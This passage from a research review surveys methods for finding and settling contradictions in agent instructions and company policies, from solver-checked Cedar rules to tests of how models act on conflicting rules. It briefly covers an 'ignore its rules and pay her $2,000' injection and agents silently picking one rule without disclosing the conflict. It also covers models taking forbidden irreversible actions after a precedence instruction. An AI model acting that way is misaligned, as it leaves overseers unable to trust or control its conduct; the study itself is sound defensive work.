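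For independently written policies, the most important result is that the verifiers found a smaller share of the contradictions between documents than of those within one document. In the local government's policies, they found 82–94% of contradictions within a document but only 55–59% of those between documents. In the university's policies, they found 85–89% within a document and 74–83% between documents. Contradictions between documents were probably harder to find because the researchers had reworded them in the vocabulary of the second document, so the two clauses shared few words. Policies by different authors will often differ in vocabulary too.

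### How accurate is the whole method?

Sami and colleagues report accuracy as an F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines precision (the share of reported contradictions that are real) with recall (the share of real contradictions that the tool reports). With GPT-5.1 as the verifier, CLASH scored .840 on the local government's policies and .869 on the university's. It scored .921 on 52 confidentiality agreements, but with Llama 4 Maverick instead of GPT-5.1.

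The abstract says two simpler methods scored at most .340 "in matched comparisons". One of these uses a natural language inference classifier, a small model trained to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and scored at most .335 on the confidentiality agreements. Such a classifier scored .611 and .469 when the researchers gave it the pairs that CLASH had already selected from the other two collections. These scores are still well below GPT-5.1's, but the gap is much smaller than the abstract suggests. The classifier almost always missed conflicts over deadlines or over who had the authority to decide something, which often involve no opposing words.

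The other method, which most people would try first, is to give a language model a whole document and ask for all the contradictions in it. The models found more than 90% of the contradictions within a single document, but fewer than 14% of their reports were correct, which gave F1 scores between .201 and .232. CLASH scored between .640 and .809 on the same contradictions. The researchers tried the whole-document method only with Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick, and stronger models may do better.

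All these scores depend on what counts as a known contradiction. Sami and colleagues wrote all 150 contradictions in the local government's and the university's documents themselves. For each, they chose a clause that stated an enforceable rule and wrote another that conflicted with it, for example by changing a deadline or giving the final decision to a different official. Planted contradictions may be clearer than those that develop over years of revisions. Human annotators found the 409 contradictions in the confidentiality agreements, but each is between a clause and one of 12 fixed statements, so they don't test whether a tool can compare two authors' rules. The researchers also chose the agreements with the most contradictions.

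### Five contradictions that nobody had planted

Sami and colleagues then looked for real contradictions in the original documents and in 27 volumes of the US Defense Department's rules for civilian staff. Four language models voted on the pairs that CLASH reported, and the researchers checked the remaining ones against the sources. They found none in the local government's policies, three in the university's and two in the Defense Department's:

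- Two university policies require differently named forms for the same report of discrimination.
- One university regulation allows the dismissal of employees without permanent status and gives them no right to file a grievance about it. Another lets them file one if a regulation has been wrongly applied.
- A university regulation allows a pay rise only for employees in "pay status", but guarantees people returning from unpaid leave the mandatory rises granted while they were away.
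- Two Defense Department volumes set different performance standards for the same kind of bonus.
- One volume ranks people on a reemployment list above military spouses. Another requires managers to hire a military spouse who is among the best qualified candidates.

The last is the clearest, since a single vacancy with one applicant of each kind would be a witness. Some of the others are less certain under the strict definition of a contradiction. An employee could comply with both reporting policies by filling in two forms, though the university would presumably still want to correct the form's name. The rule on pay rises is consistent if the missed rises take effect only once the person is back at work. Nobody knows how many other contradictions these documents contain, so the five finds don't show what share of contradictions CLASH can detect in practice.

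### Contradictions in a coding agent's prompt

Agents' own instructions have the same problem. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) lists conflicting instructions among the common mistakes in the files that developers write for coding agents. Mason examined the system prompts of three such agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. The prompts ranged from 245 to 1,490 lines. Mason's framework, Arbiter, examines them in two ways.

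The first is a systematic comparison, which Mason carried out only on version 2.1.50 of Claude Code. Mason divided the prompt into 56 blocks and labelled each by hand with the topics or tools it governs and whether it requires, forbids, advises or informs. Arbiter then applies five rules to pairs of blocks. They look for

- a requirement in one block that conflicts with a prohibition in another;
- the same requirement in different words;
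- verbatim copies;
- unclear priorities;
- a block that depends on another without mentioning it.

With 56 blocks and five rules, this could take 15,680 checks, but the labels cut the number to between 100 and 200.

The analysis found 21 problems: thirteen overlapping instructions, two unclear priorities, two hidden dependencies and four direct contradictions. All four contradictions concern TodoWrite, a tool for keeping a task list. One part of the prompt requires the agent to "ALWAYS use" it, while the instructions for saving code changes and submitting them for review forbid its use. An agent saving changes has to break one of these instructions. In a firewall this would be a generalization, a narrow exception to a wide rule, and the prompt's writers may well have intended it. But a firewall's exception takes effect because it comes first in the list, and nothing in the prompt gives the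 narrower instruction priority.

Mason writes that a program could have detected 20 of the 21 problems without a language model, by checking for overlapping scopes and opposite demands. But somebody would first have to label the blocks, which is the difficult part. Arbiter's accuracy is also unknown, because the 21 problems are both the reported result and the only answer key, and no second person has labelled the prompt.

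Arbiter's other method is an open-ended search. A language model receives the prompt with a deliberately vague instruction to read it carefully and note anything interesting. Each later model also receives the earlier findings, which it must not repeat. Ten models examined Claude Code's prompt, two Codex CLI's and three Gemini CLI's, producing 152 findings for $0.27. Many concerned matters other than contradictions, such as security, costs or the loss of users' saved preferences in Gemini CLI. One contradiction was in Gemini CLI's prompt, which requires a sentence of explanation before every tool call but limits the output to fewer than three lines. The agent cannot follow both rules in a task that needs several calls.

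In October 2026, after an outside review, Mason corrected three statements about this search. The original paper said that each search ended only after three models in a row saw no need to continue, but this was true only for Claude Code. The other two searches stopped the first time a model declined. The paper also claimed that human review and agreement between models protected against invented findings, but Mason had recorded no verdicts on individual findings, and the ban on repetition kept the models from confirming each other's findings. Mason now presents the claim that different models discover different kinds of problems only as a hypothesis, because the ban on repetition would have produced varied findings even from a single model.

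The precision of the 152 findings is therefore unknown. When language models searched whole documents in both Aryal's and Sami's experiments, most of the problems they reported were false alarms, so the number of findings is weak evidence of how many real problems the prompts contain.

### Can a model detect a conflict that it smooths over?

Mason argues that an agent cannot detect a conflict between its instructions if it must also resolve that conflict, because the judgement that lets it work under contradictory instructions also keeps it from recognising the contradiction. If so, asking an agent to check its own instructions would be pointless.

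Two experiments contradict this strong form of the claim. In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted conflicts in instructions for tasks such as writing an email, for example by asking for both exactly five sentences and at least ten. When asked whether an instruction contained a conflict, DeepSeek-R1 achieved an F1 score of 91.5%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3% and GPT-4o 84.9%. When just given the tasks, GPT-4o answered without mentioning any conflict in 97.5% of cases with one or two conflicts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet warned the user most often, but in only 45% of cases.

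In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference in five small and medium-sized models. They assigned each model two opposing personalities at once, such as risk-seeking and risk-averse, without saying which took priority. The models mentioned the conflict in 96% of replies when asked whether the two personalities were compatible, but in only half when asked for ordinary advice, such as whether to bet a day's income on a horse race.

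The same model can therefore detect a conflict when asked about it but fail to mention it during a task. Lee and colleagues call this a disclosure gap and reject the explanation that models can't recognise the conflict. But asking whether two personalities are compatible already points to the problem, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model detected the conflict while giving advice. He and colleagues provide better evidence on this point because they also asked about instructions that contained no conflict. However, their instructions averaged only 139 words, and a model may do worse with a system prompt of more than a thousand lines.

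He and colleagues also tried telling models to look for conflicts before starting each task and to ask the user about any they found. Four models then asked for clarification in 82–96% of the tasks that contained a conflict, but also in 22–53% of those that didn't. Customers would find so many unnecessary questions from the shop's agent very annoying. The shop would do better to have a model compare the four teams' rules before the agent starts work, when a false alarm takes a few minutes of an employee's time and doesn't hold up a customer.

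## What do agents do when two conflicting rules both apply?

Comparing the shop's rules can reveal that the refund duty and the night ban contradict each other, but not whether the agent will refund the kettle. A firewall would apply whichever rule came first, and an access-control system would use its combining algorithm. A language model has no fixed procedure, so finding out what it does requires testing it on requests where both rules apply.

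Yan and colleagues did this on a large scale in the experiment mentioned earlier, using a method called WIRE.

### From a prompt to a verdict

One prompt for a coding agent has a rule to refactor (reorganise) code whenever that would make it more efficient. Another rule in the same prompt requires the agent to inform the user "without modifying code" when they request a feature that already exists. WIRE takes this pair of rules through five steps.

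The first step is to extract the rules. WIRE picks out the passages that impose a standing requirement and skips headings, explanations and most examples. For instance, it skips the heading "Safety" but extracts a rule under that heading that bans disclosing a secret. WIRE keeps the exact words of each rule for the last step.

It then encodes each rule as one or more clauses in a small formal language called PyRule. Each clause specifies when it applies and what it requires or forbids. The refactoring rule becomes a single clause that requires a refactoring edit if the code needs one. The other rule becomes several clauses, because the agent must check whether the feature exists, must not edit the code if it does, and must tell the user. PyRule can also record softer wording such as "prefer", but WIRE ignores it when searching for conflicts.

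Next, WIRE compares clauses from different rules, two at a time. It rules out most pairs immediately because the clauses concern different decisions or are compatible, as when one requires an edit and the other permits it. For the remaining pairs, a satisfiability solver checks whether both clauses can apply at once and conflict. It finds that the refactoring requirement and the ban on editing conflict in a situation where the code needs refactoring and the feature already exists.

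The fourth step turns this situation into a request a user might write. WIRE searches public collections of chatbot conversations and code changes for a request to which both rules apply. If it finds none, it adds a sentence or two to an existing request, and if that fails too, a language model writes a new one. The request for the refactoring pair began as a short description of a real code change, "Refactoring title code", and continued with a request for a feature that formats titles automatically. A model then checks that the request is concrete and that both rules apply to it, but not whether any reply could satisfy both.

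Finally, the tested models receive the unedited prompt and the request, normally five times each. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads each reply and the exact words of both rules, then decides whether each rule applied and whether the reply complied with it. Because the judge uses the original text, a mistake in the PyRule version can lead to a pointless test but shouldn't lead the judge to report a violation of a rule that nobody wrote.

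In 120 runs with the refactoring pair, the models obeyed both rules 34 times, only the refactoring rule 26 times, only the ban on editing 25 times, and neither rule 35 times.

The 34 runs suggest that these rules do not strictly contradict each other. An agent could tell the user that the feature exists and still refactor the rest of the code, if the ban covers only edits made for the sake of that feature. The 35 runs that broke both rules are harder to excuse, because an agent could have obeyed one rule even if the two had been incompatible. An agent breaks both if, for example, it builds the feature again and leaves the inefficient code alone.

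### What happened across six prompts

The six prompts belong to Manus, a general-purpose agent; the coding agents OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent; Lovable, which builds apps; ChatGPT with GPT-5; and Google's Gemini Diffusion. WIRE extracted 276 rules from them and encoded these as 560 clauses. It then made 30,944 comparisons between clauses, which left 170 candidate pairs of rules. WIRE found 1,402 witnesses for these pairs, which led to 13,335 usable trials. A trial is usable if both rules still apply after the model replies and the judge can assess compliance with each.

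| Prompt | Rules | Candidate pairs | Usable trials | Obeyed both | Only the earlier rule | Only the later rule | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 69 | 33 | 2,616 | 25.6% | 29.4% | 22.8% | 22.2% |
| OpenHands | 47 | 39 | 4,659 | 52.3% | 10.9% | 23.4% | 13.4% |
| Lovable | 36 | 60 | 4,719 | 23.3% | 16.4% | 25.4% | 34.9% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 12 | 4 | 83 | 37.3% | 7.2% | 37.3% | 18.1% |
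| Gemini Diffusion | 31 | 12 | 526 | 45.8% | 45.8% | 5.3% | 3.0% |
| ChatGPT | 81 | 22 | 732 | 32.8% | 9.3% | 41.7% | 16.3% |
| All | 276 | 170 | 13,335 | 35.4% | 17.7% | 24.4% | 22.5% |

Prompt length is a poor guide to the number of conflicts. Almost one in ten of the 630 pairs formed by Lovable's 36 rules is a candidate conflict, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of the 3,240 pairs formed by ChatGPT's 81 rules. Lovable's prompt also has the worst results of the six, with models breaking both rules in more than a third of its trials.

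What an agent does also depends on its model. Yan and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and MiniMax-M2 on four of the prompts. With Lovable's prompt, MiniMax-M2 followed both rules in 35.9% of trials, while Llama 4 Scout followed both in 10.8% and broke both in 49.4%. With Manus's prompt, Llama more often followed only the earlier rule, while GPT-5 more often followed only the later one. Two shops with identical rules could therefore get opposite results by choosing different models. Results varied less with OpenHands's prompt, where the models followed both rules in 46.3% to 59.5% of trials.

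Yan and colleagues also repeated the Manus and Lovable tests with three of the models making actual tool calls, for which the test program returned prepared results. The share of trials that satisfied both rules rose from 26.0% to 40.0% for Manus, but only from 20.0% to 22.5% for Lovable, where the models also broke both rules slightly more often. Testing only an agent's written replies may therefore give a misleading picture of how it acts when using tools.

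### How much of this is due to the conflict?

The experiment isn't enough to answer this question, because Yan and colleagues included no pairs of compatible rules for comparison. They also never removed one of the two conflicting rules to see whether the models would then obey the other.

Some of the candidate pairs are also compatible as written. In an example from ChatGPT's prompt, one rule requires the model to create an image immediately, without asking questions, unless the image includes the user. The next rule requires the model to ask the user for a photo in that case. The witness is a request for two images, one of the Eiffel Tower and one of the user standing in front of it. The model can satisfy both rules by drawing the first and asking for a photo for the second, and sometimes it did. At other times it asked unnecessary questions about the first image or produced elaborate suggestions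 for the second. In these cases the model failed to work out which rule covers which part of the request. Such failures matter in practice, but editing the rules to remove a contradiction wouldn't fix them, since the rules are already compatible.

The judge is another source of error. A human rater who assessed 466 samples without seeing the judge's answers agreed with 84.2% of its labels. Each sample has four labels, two for whether the rules applied and two for compliance, and one wrong label can put a trial in the wrong column. The share of correctly sorted trials is therefore probably below 84.2%, and Yan and colleagues advise against relying on small differences. The rater found fewer errors in the earlier steps, judging 95.0% of a sample of extracted rules and 93.8% of encoded ones faithful to the source, and finding no missed conflicts in 80 pairs that WIRE had rejected.

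The witnesses were also chosen to cause problems, so the results don't show how often real users trigger these conflicts. And because WIRE took each pair of rules from a single prompt, the results don't show what happens when the two rules come from different authors. Rules from different authors may conflict more openly, since nobody has tried to make them fit together, or they may be harder to relate because they use different vocabulary. WIRE could be run on several policies joined together, and this would be inexpensive, since the model calls for all six prompts cost about $374.

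Newer models have replaced all four that Yan and colleagues tested, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with the newer ones.

### Ranking rules by source

AI developers train their models to handle one kind of conflict, between instructions of different priority. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) describes an instruction hierarchy, under which a model should follow lower-priority instructions, such as a user's requests, only when they don't conflict with higher-priority ones, such as system policies. Developers teach this by fine-tuning a model on simulated conflicts. Chen and colleagues found that training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA contained no conflicts between two goals, and that adding some made models follow the hierarchy more reliably.

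The hierarchy's main purpose is security. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) explains that many attacks on language models can be treated as failures of this hierarchy. If a customer orders the shop's agent to ignore its rules and pay her $2,000, the system prompt outranks her order. An instruction hidden in a web page that the agent reads normally ranks below both the system prompt and the user's messages, because it arrives as a tool result.

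But the hierarchy ranks types of message, and the shop's four teams all write in the system prompt. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* that such schemes treat all instructions in the same type of message as equal. OpenAI's version has only five levels, which the model learns during training. A model could follow this hierarchy perfectly and still have no basis for choosing between the refund duty and the night ban.

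An obvious remedy is to number the rules by priority and have the model follow the rule with the lower number when two conflict. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 853 tasks with up to 12 priority levels. In about half of them, the model had to write a short program while following the highest-ranked of several conflicting instructions on details such as indentation and variable names. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 42.7% of all the tasks correctly, followed by GPT-5.4 with 39.4%. Both are newer than the models in Yan and colleagues' experiment, but they also have successors now.

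These scores understate how well models settle a single conflict, because one mistake fails the whole task and a typical programming task had six winning instructions. More reasoning improved the scores. GPT-5.4 completed 15.5% of the programming tasks with reasoning turned off and 60.9% with it set to high. Accuracy generally fell as the number of levels rose, and some models' results changed by about eight percentage points when the researchers wrote the same ranking in a different notation.

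Even if a model followed every ranking, someone would still have to supply the ranking. Zhang and colleagues assigned priorities at random, which is reasonable in a test of obedience. In the shop, someone would have to decide whether customer service outranks the fraud team, and the two teams have no reason to agree. If the skills came from unrelated publishers, only the business that installs them could decide, and it would first have to know about the conflict.

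### When neither source outranks the other

In *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, Pandey (2026) studied conflicts between a skill and an agent's saved notes about its user. In one scenario, the notes record that the user always deploys an application to one server, the skill requires a different server, and the user asks the agent to deploy the application without naming a server. Pandey argues that neither source should always take precedence. An agent that always followed its skills couldn't adapt to its user, and one that always followed its notes might ignore a security update because the user once did things differently.

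Three openly available models worked through 52 such scenarios. How often they followed the skill depended on the model and the type of conflict. The models differed most over permissions, for example when the notes forbid changing a database without the user's approval and the skill requires the agent to change it immediately. Llama 3.3 70B followed the skill in 97% of these cases and GPT-OSS-20B in 28%, the highest and lowest rates for any type of conflict.

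Pandey then added a sentence to the prompt giving skills "absolute and total precedence". The two larger models mostly complied, but still followed the notes in up to 17% of cases, depending on the type of conflict. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, still followed the notes in most conflicts over facts and procedures. GPT-OSS-20B had usually declined to take irreversible actions that the user had forbidden, but with the new sentence it took them in 90% of cases. Someone who added such a sentence to settle conflicts over server addresses could therefore remove a safety limit without realising it.

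The order of the rules also affects the outcome, though not consistently. Laddha and colleagues put two conflicting lines in the same system message, one labelled as the operator's policy and the other as the configuration of a code repository. Of the replies that followed either line, only 10.8% to 36.2% followed the second. When the two lines were in separate messages, the first lost much of its advantage, and many models usually followed the later one. In a study by He and colleagues, models given a single writing instruction with two conflicting requirements more often satisfied the later one. Yan and colleagues' results favoured the earlier rule in Gemini Diffusion's prompt and the later one in ChatGPT's, but they didn't reorder the rules to test whether position was the cause. Moving a rule up or down a prompt therefore doesn't reliably give it priority, whereas in a firewall it would.

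Models don't always choose one side outright. When Lee and colleagues assigned models two opposing personalities, 45% of the answers followed only one, 30% were compromises, 23% dealt with the two separately, and 2% were refusals. Over a third of the compromises leaned towards one side. A compromise may be the best answer when the instructions concern tone or attitude, but for the kettle, a half refund would break both rules.

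### Do agents report the conflict?

An agent that can't satisfy both rules can at least report the conflict. As described earlier, He and colleagues found that models that recognise conflicts well when asked about them seldom mention them while doing a task. When an instruction contained one or two conflicts, the best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, asked the user to clarify in 36% of cases and resolved the conflict itself, with an explanation, in another 9%.

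Models in the Claude family acknowledged conflicts more often as the number of conflicts grew. Claude 3.5 Sonnet acknowledged a problem in 32% of cases with one or two conflicts and in 64% of those with five or six. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, usually didn't mention conflicts, although it identified nearly all instructions with more than two when asked directly. This is a problem for policies that are mostly sound, because models are least likely to mention a contradiction when it is the only one.

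Pandey's agents were even less communicative, disclosing nothing about the conflict in 89% of all runs. When they acted through a tool, 98.8% of their replies contained only the tool call. Pandey notes that such a reply leaves no place for an explanation, so this figure may partly reflect the format of the test. In normal use, an agent often writes a message after its tools have finished and might mention the conflict then. The figures for silence are also more likely to be too high than too low, although Pandey calls them lower bounds. Pandey detected disclosures by searching for certain phrases, and a search that misses unusual wording would count some disclosures as silence.

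Reporting a conflict is most useful if the report reaches someone who can resolve it. In He and colleagues' tests, the user had written the conflicting requirements and could choose between them. The kettle's owner can't change the shop's refund policy, and would presumably choose the refund. The agent would have to alert an employee with authority over both teams' rules, and the shop would have to give the agent a way to do so. Anthropic places the responsibility on the people who write the instructions, advising Claude Code users to review their files periodically and remove conflicts.

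### Merging skills before the agent starts

SkillFusion, by Huang and colleagues, resolves conflicts in advance. It uses a language model to combine several independently written skills into one, which an agent can use for many tasks. Unlike WIRE, it was designed for texts by different authors.

The program first splits each skill into separate instructions, including some that it infers from the skill's scripts. It records the scope of each and assigns it one of five types: format, behaviour, tool, priority or style. It then looks for three kinds of interaction:

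- Hard conflicts, in which two instructions demand incompatible actions at the same point.
- Soft conflicts, in which they pull in different directions without being incompatible, such as a preference for short code and a preference for extensive comments.
- Redundancy, in which one instruction repeats another.

Comparing every pair of instructions would be slow and would produce many false alarms, so SkillFusion begins with pairs that have the same type and overlapping scopes. Because this filter makes mistakes when the program has misjudged a type or scope, a second pass brings back pairs if their type or scope is uncertain, if either instruction applies everywhere, or if their wording is very similar. In the three collections of skills that Huang and colleagues used, between 7.8% and 19.0% of all pairs passed this filter. A model classifies each one, and if it isn't confident, a second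 model told to be sceptical reconsiders the verdict.

For a hard conflict, the program first tries to separate the two instructions by scope. For example, it replaces the spreadsheet skills' conflicting instructions about an add-on library with one instruction to use the library for editing workbooks and standard tools for auditing them. If it can't separate the scopes, it gives one instruction priority. For a soft conflict, it writes a new instruction meant to satisfy both originals and checks it against each. For a redundant pair, it keeps the more specific version.

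In the kettle case, one rule would need priority over the other, because the kettle is faulty and it is after 10 p.m. SkillFusion instructs its model not to invent a difference in scope to avoid choosing between rules. The model may favour whichever instruction "produces more correct results", which makes sense for spreadsheets but doesn't settle whether to give a refund. It would have to guess what the shop wants, just as the agent does at 11 p.m. But SkillFusion writes the choice into a document before any customer is involved, so the shop can read and correct it.

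### Does merging help?

Huang and colleagues tested the merged skills on 400 spreadsheet tasks, 812 website tasks and 500 software repairs, with five public skills for each area. They compared SkillFusion with a simpler method in which a model rewrites the skills as one text, criticises the result and revises it. SkillFusion raised the share of tasks that agents completed by 4.8 percentage points for spreadsheets, 4.0 for websites and 3.8 for software repairs. Two other models that used the same merged skills for spreadsheet and website tasks also did better, by 1.5 to 2.9 points. On the spreadsheet tasks, simply joining the five skills gave worse results than using no skills.

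Resolving contradictions can't account for much of this improvement, because SkillFusion found hardly any. Of 16,483 possible pairs of instructions from different skills, it classified seven as hard conflicts, 239 as soft conflicts and 37 as redundant. The skills in each collection came from several publishers and covered related work, so this is some evidence that independently written skills for the same kind of task seldom contradict each other outright. It is weaker evidence about company policies, whose authors often have opposing aims.

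In a separate audit, Huang and colleagues compared SkillFusion's verdicts with human labels for 300 pairs, 60 of them incompatible. With the strict filter alone, SkillFusion missed 24 of the 60, and a second pass recovered 14 of those. The final version therefore found 50, with nine false alarms, and its F1 score was .840, up from .713 with the strict filter alone. Checking every pair without a filter found 55 but raised 24 false alarms. False alarms probably make up a larger share of what the program reports on the real collections, because incompatible pairs are far rarer there than in the audit.

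Huang and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to measuring the harm a conflict causes. They gave artificial skills about programming style to an agent that had to write short programs. The agent succeeded in 82.3% of attempts with a single skill, 77.6% with soft conflicts, 75.8% with redundant instructions, 71.6% with hard conflicts and 63.1% with all three problems together. Hard conflicts were the most damaging single problem. But redundant instructions also reduced success by 6.5 points without contradicting anything, so part of the harm attributed to conflicts may come from giving the agent more text to follow. A comparison with several compatible skills of the same length would have separated the two effects.

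Merging also loses some instructions. Of the 346 that SkillFusion extracted from the three collections, 22 were neither kept nor covered by a new instruction in the merged skills. Huang and colleagues mainly measured whether agents completed their tasks, and losing a prohibition doesn't necessarily lower the completion rate. If the shop merged its four policies this way and lost the rule about manager approval, its agent might appear to improve because it would complete more refunds.

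## Can plain-language policies be translated into formal ones and checked there?

Merging skills produces another plain-language text, which the agent's model can still misread or ignore. A more ambitious proposal is to translate every author's rules into a formal policy language, check the combined set with a solver, and have a separate program enforce the result. The model then only proposes actions, such as a $40 refund, and the program allows or blocks each one.

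This can work because a language model only produces text. Other software turns that text into tool calls, such as a money transfer, so a check at that point covers whatever the agent does through its tools. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that developers should treat the model as untrusted, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs, because attackers keep getting past defences inside the model. An outside check also stops unintentional mistakes. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, found that agents given their rules only in the prompt broke enforceable rules in 20% to 78% of tasks. Checks outside the model eliminated these violations without reducing the number of tasks the agents completed.

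### The refund limit in Cedar

Cedar, the open-source language from Amazon's cloud division AWS, has two kinds of rule, permit and forbid. Each can specify who is acting (the principal), the action and the thing acted on (the resource). It can also have conditions after "when" and exceptions after "unless". With simplified field names, three of the shop's four rules might look like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"Refund", resource)
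when { context.faulty };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"Refund", resource)
when { context.amount > 500 }
unless { context.managerApproved };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"Refund", resource)
when { context.hour >= 22 };
```

The second rule is finance's refund limit. Cedar allows a request if at least one permit applies and no forbid does, regardless of the rules' order. This combines default deny with deny-overrides, so without customer service's permit the shop could not pay any refunds. With all three rules, the agent can refund the kettle at 3 p.m. but not at 11 p.m.

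The translation has already changed two of the policies. As in XACML, customer service's duty to refund faulty items has become a permission. The night ban now ends at midnight, because at 00:30 the hour is 0, which is less than 22. The fraud team surely meant the ban to continue past midnight.

Something also has to supply the values in the fields. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives a sample rule for bulk discounts that takes the customer's tier from a login token, which the model can't alter, and the order quantity from the model's tool call. The shop can take the time from a clock, but the agent will usually have to judge from the conversation whether the kettle is faulty. If the agent also fills in the field for the manager's approval, it can get past finance's limit by mistakenly recording that it has approval.

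### What a solver can prove

Cedar has no loops and no memory of earlier requests, so a program can turn a set of rules into a formula that describes exactly which requests the set allows. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents a free tool that passes these formulas to an SMT solver, which checks whether any values, including numbers and text, can make a formula true. AWS used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to prove that the formulas match how Cedar behaves. So if the tool finds two sets of rules equivalent, they agree on every possible request, and if it finds a difference, they disagree on at least one.

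The tool can compare an old set of rules with a new one and classify the new set as equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable, meaning that each allows something the other doesn't. In AWS's example, a photo app has one long rule that lets users view their own photos and any public image. A developer splits it into three short ones: owners may view their photos, everyone may view image files, and nobody may view private files. Each rule looks reasonable, but the tool classifies the new set as less permissive. Because a ban always overrides a permission, owners can no longer view their own private photos. The developer can fix this by making privacy an exception to the second rule instead of a separate ban.

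The tool can also look for likely mistakes within one set:

- A permit has no effect because another permit already allows all its requests. AWS calls this shadowing, but in firewall research it would be redundancy.
- A permit's conditions can never all hold. One sample refund rule requires the customer's tier to be both gold and platinum, because its author wrote "and" instead of "or".
- A permit has no effect because a forbid covers all its requests.
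- The rules deny every request for some action.

A related check finds rules that always allow an action, such as one that permits bulk discounts for orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100.

The third finding comes closest to the contradiction over the kettle. In AWS's example, one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, and another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers, so the permit can never take effect. The shop's night ban cancels customer service's permit only after 10 p.m., so the permit still works during the day and this check, as AWS describes it, would not report a problem. The shop could compare its rules with and without the night ban, and the tool would classify the set with the ban as less permissive. But it would do the same for any ban that has an effect, so someone would still have to ask customer service whether it objects.

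### Checking one policy or all of them

AWS sells this kind of enforcement as AgentCore Policy, which became generally available in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). It runs at a gateway between the agent and its tools and blocks every call that no rule permits. If the rules would block every call to a tool, the gateway hides that tool from the agent. The software generates the vocabulary for the rules from the gateway's list of tools (AWS, *Schema constraints*).

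Administrators can write rules in Cedar or describe them in English, in which case a language model writes the Cedar policies. The software first checks that each generated policy refers only to tools and inputs that exist. A solver then looks for policies that allow everything, deny everything, or have conditions that can never be met. AWS's *PolicyGenerationAsset* shows that the findings are attached to each generated policy separately. PolicyLayer's *policy_generation_list_assets*, a page from another vendor, lists "not translatable" as a possible result.

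When an administrator adds a policy to those already in force, the analysis widens to cover the new policy's interactions with all the existing ones, according to AWS's *Policy create and update*. By default, AWS rejects the new policy if the analysis finds any problem. Administrators can also run a policy in log-only mode first to collect data on its effects.

Only the wider check can find problems between policies written by different authors. The permit for gold customers and the ban on refunds under $500 are each fine alone. Two teams could generate them separately, see no warnings, and not discover that one cancels the other until the second team tries to add its policy. The check covers only rules in the gateway's own language, so if a skill forbids refunds in plain English, the solver won't account for that unless somebody translates the skill too.

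### AutoCedar: agreeing on the meaning first

A language model can write a Cedar policy that looks right but allows the wrong requests. In *AUTOCEDAR*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by settling what the plain-language policy means before any model writes the Cedar version. In their main example, a musician shares an album through an app. Band members and the producer may download any track, but nobody may download a track under embargo. Their system, AutoCedar, works in five steps, and a reviewer (a person or another model) must approve the results of the first three.

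1. It builds the vocabulary. If this gives each user only a role such as "band member", members of any band could download the album. The vocabulary has to link each track to an album, a band and that band's members. No later check can detect this mistake.
2. It works out how the sentences fit together. The producer's right to download is a second way to get permission, and the embargo restricts everyone.
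3. It translates each sentence into a short Cedar condition.
4. It combines the conditions into two sets for each kind of action: *L*, the requests that the finished policy must allow, and *U*, the requests that it may allow.
5. A model writes the policy, and a solver checks it against both sets.

If *A* is the set of requests that the finished policy allows, it passes when

*L* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *U*

When a check fails, the model receives an instruction to tighten or loosen the policy, along with a request that the policy gets wrong, if there is one. For example, when Vatsa and colleagues removed the embargo rule from a finished policy, the solver returned a producer's request for an embargoed track, and the system's instruction was to tighten the conditions.

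AutoCedar also looks for contradictions before a model writes the policy. For each way to get permission, the solver checks whether all its conditions can hold at once. If they can't, AutoCedar finds a minimal group of conditions that contradict one another and either sends it back to the model or stops. This would catch a permission that could never apply, but it would probably miss the kettle conflict. AutoCedar would presumably treat the night ban as it treats the embargo, as a restriction on every refund. A refund for a faulty item at 3 p.m. satisfies both rules, so the check would pass. Unless the reviewer noticed, the night ban would narrow customer service's rule without warning.

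AutoCedar produced a passing policy for all 221 benchmark tasks with each of two models, at an average cost of less than five cents per task. But Vatsa and colleagues supplied the vocabulary and the target for these tasks, so the result shows that models can write Cedar to a formal specification. It doesn't show that they can interpret plain-language policies correctly.

Two other experiments test the translation itself. In the first, Vatsa and colleagues gave AutoCedar 200 plain-language requirements, each with a suitable vocabulary, and compared its policies with known correct ones. AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the right requests in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policies directly. The second experiment used 316 requests based on requirements for course registration, conference reviewing and medical records, and each method had to build its own vocabulary.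 AutoCedar's vocabulary could express 270 of the requests, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. When the model wrote the policies directly, its vocabulary could express 253 requests, and its policies decided 109 of those correctly.

### Agent instructions as policy code

Agents usually get their rules from several texts. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, give a model the agent's system prompt, tool descriptions and any policy documents, and have it write a single set of Cedar rules. Cedar's tools check the rules for syntax errors, impossible conditions and conflicts. Two further model calls then check whether the rules match the original texts. The first model revises the rules using this feedback.

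Mondl and colleagues tested the method on an agent that works with medical records, using an 88-rule policy from Hong and colleagues, who had hand-coded 23 of the rules. Mondl's team added Cedar versions of further constraints from Hong's software and applied the whole set to recordings of the agent. In ordinary tasks, the agent tried to change a record in 259 runs, and the Cedar rules blocked 253 of those runs. They blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which Hong's hand-coded checks had already been active.

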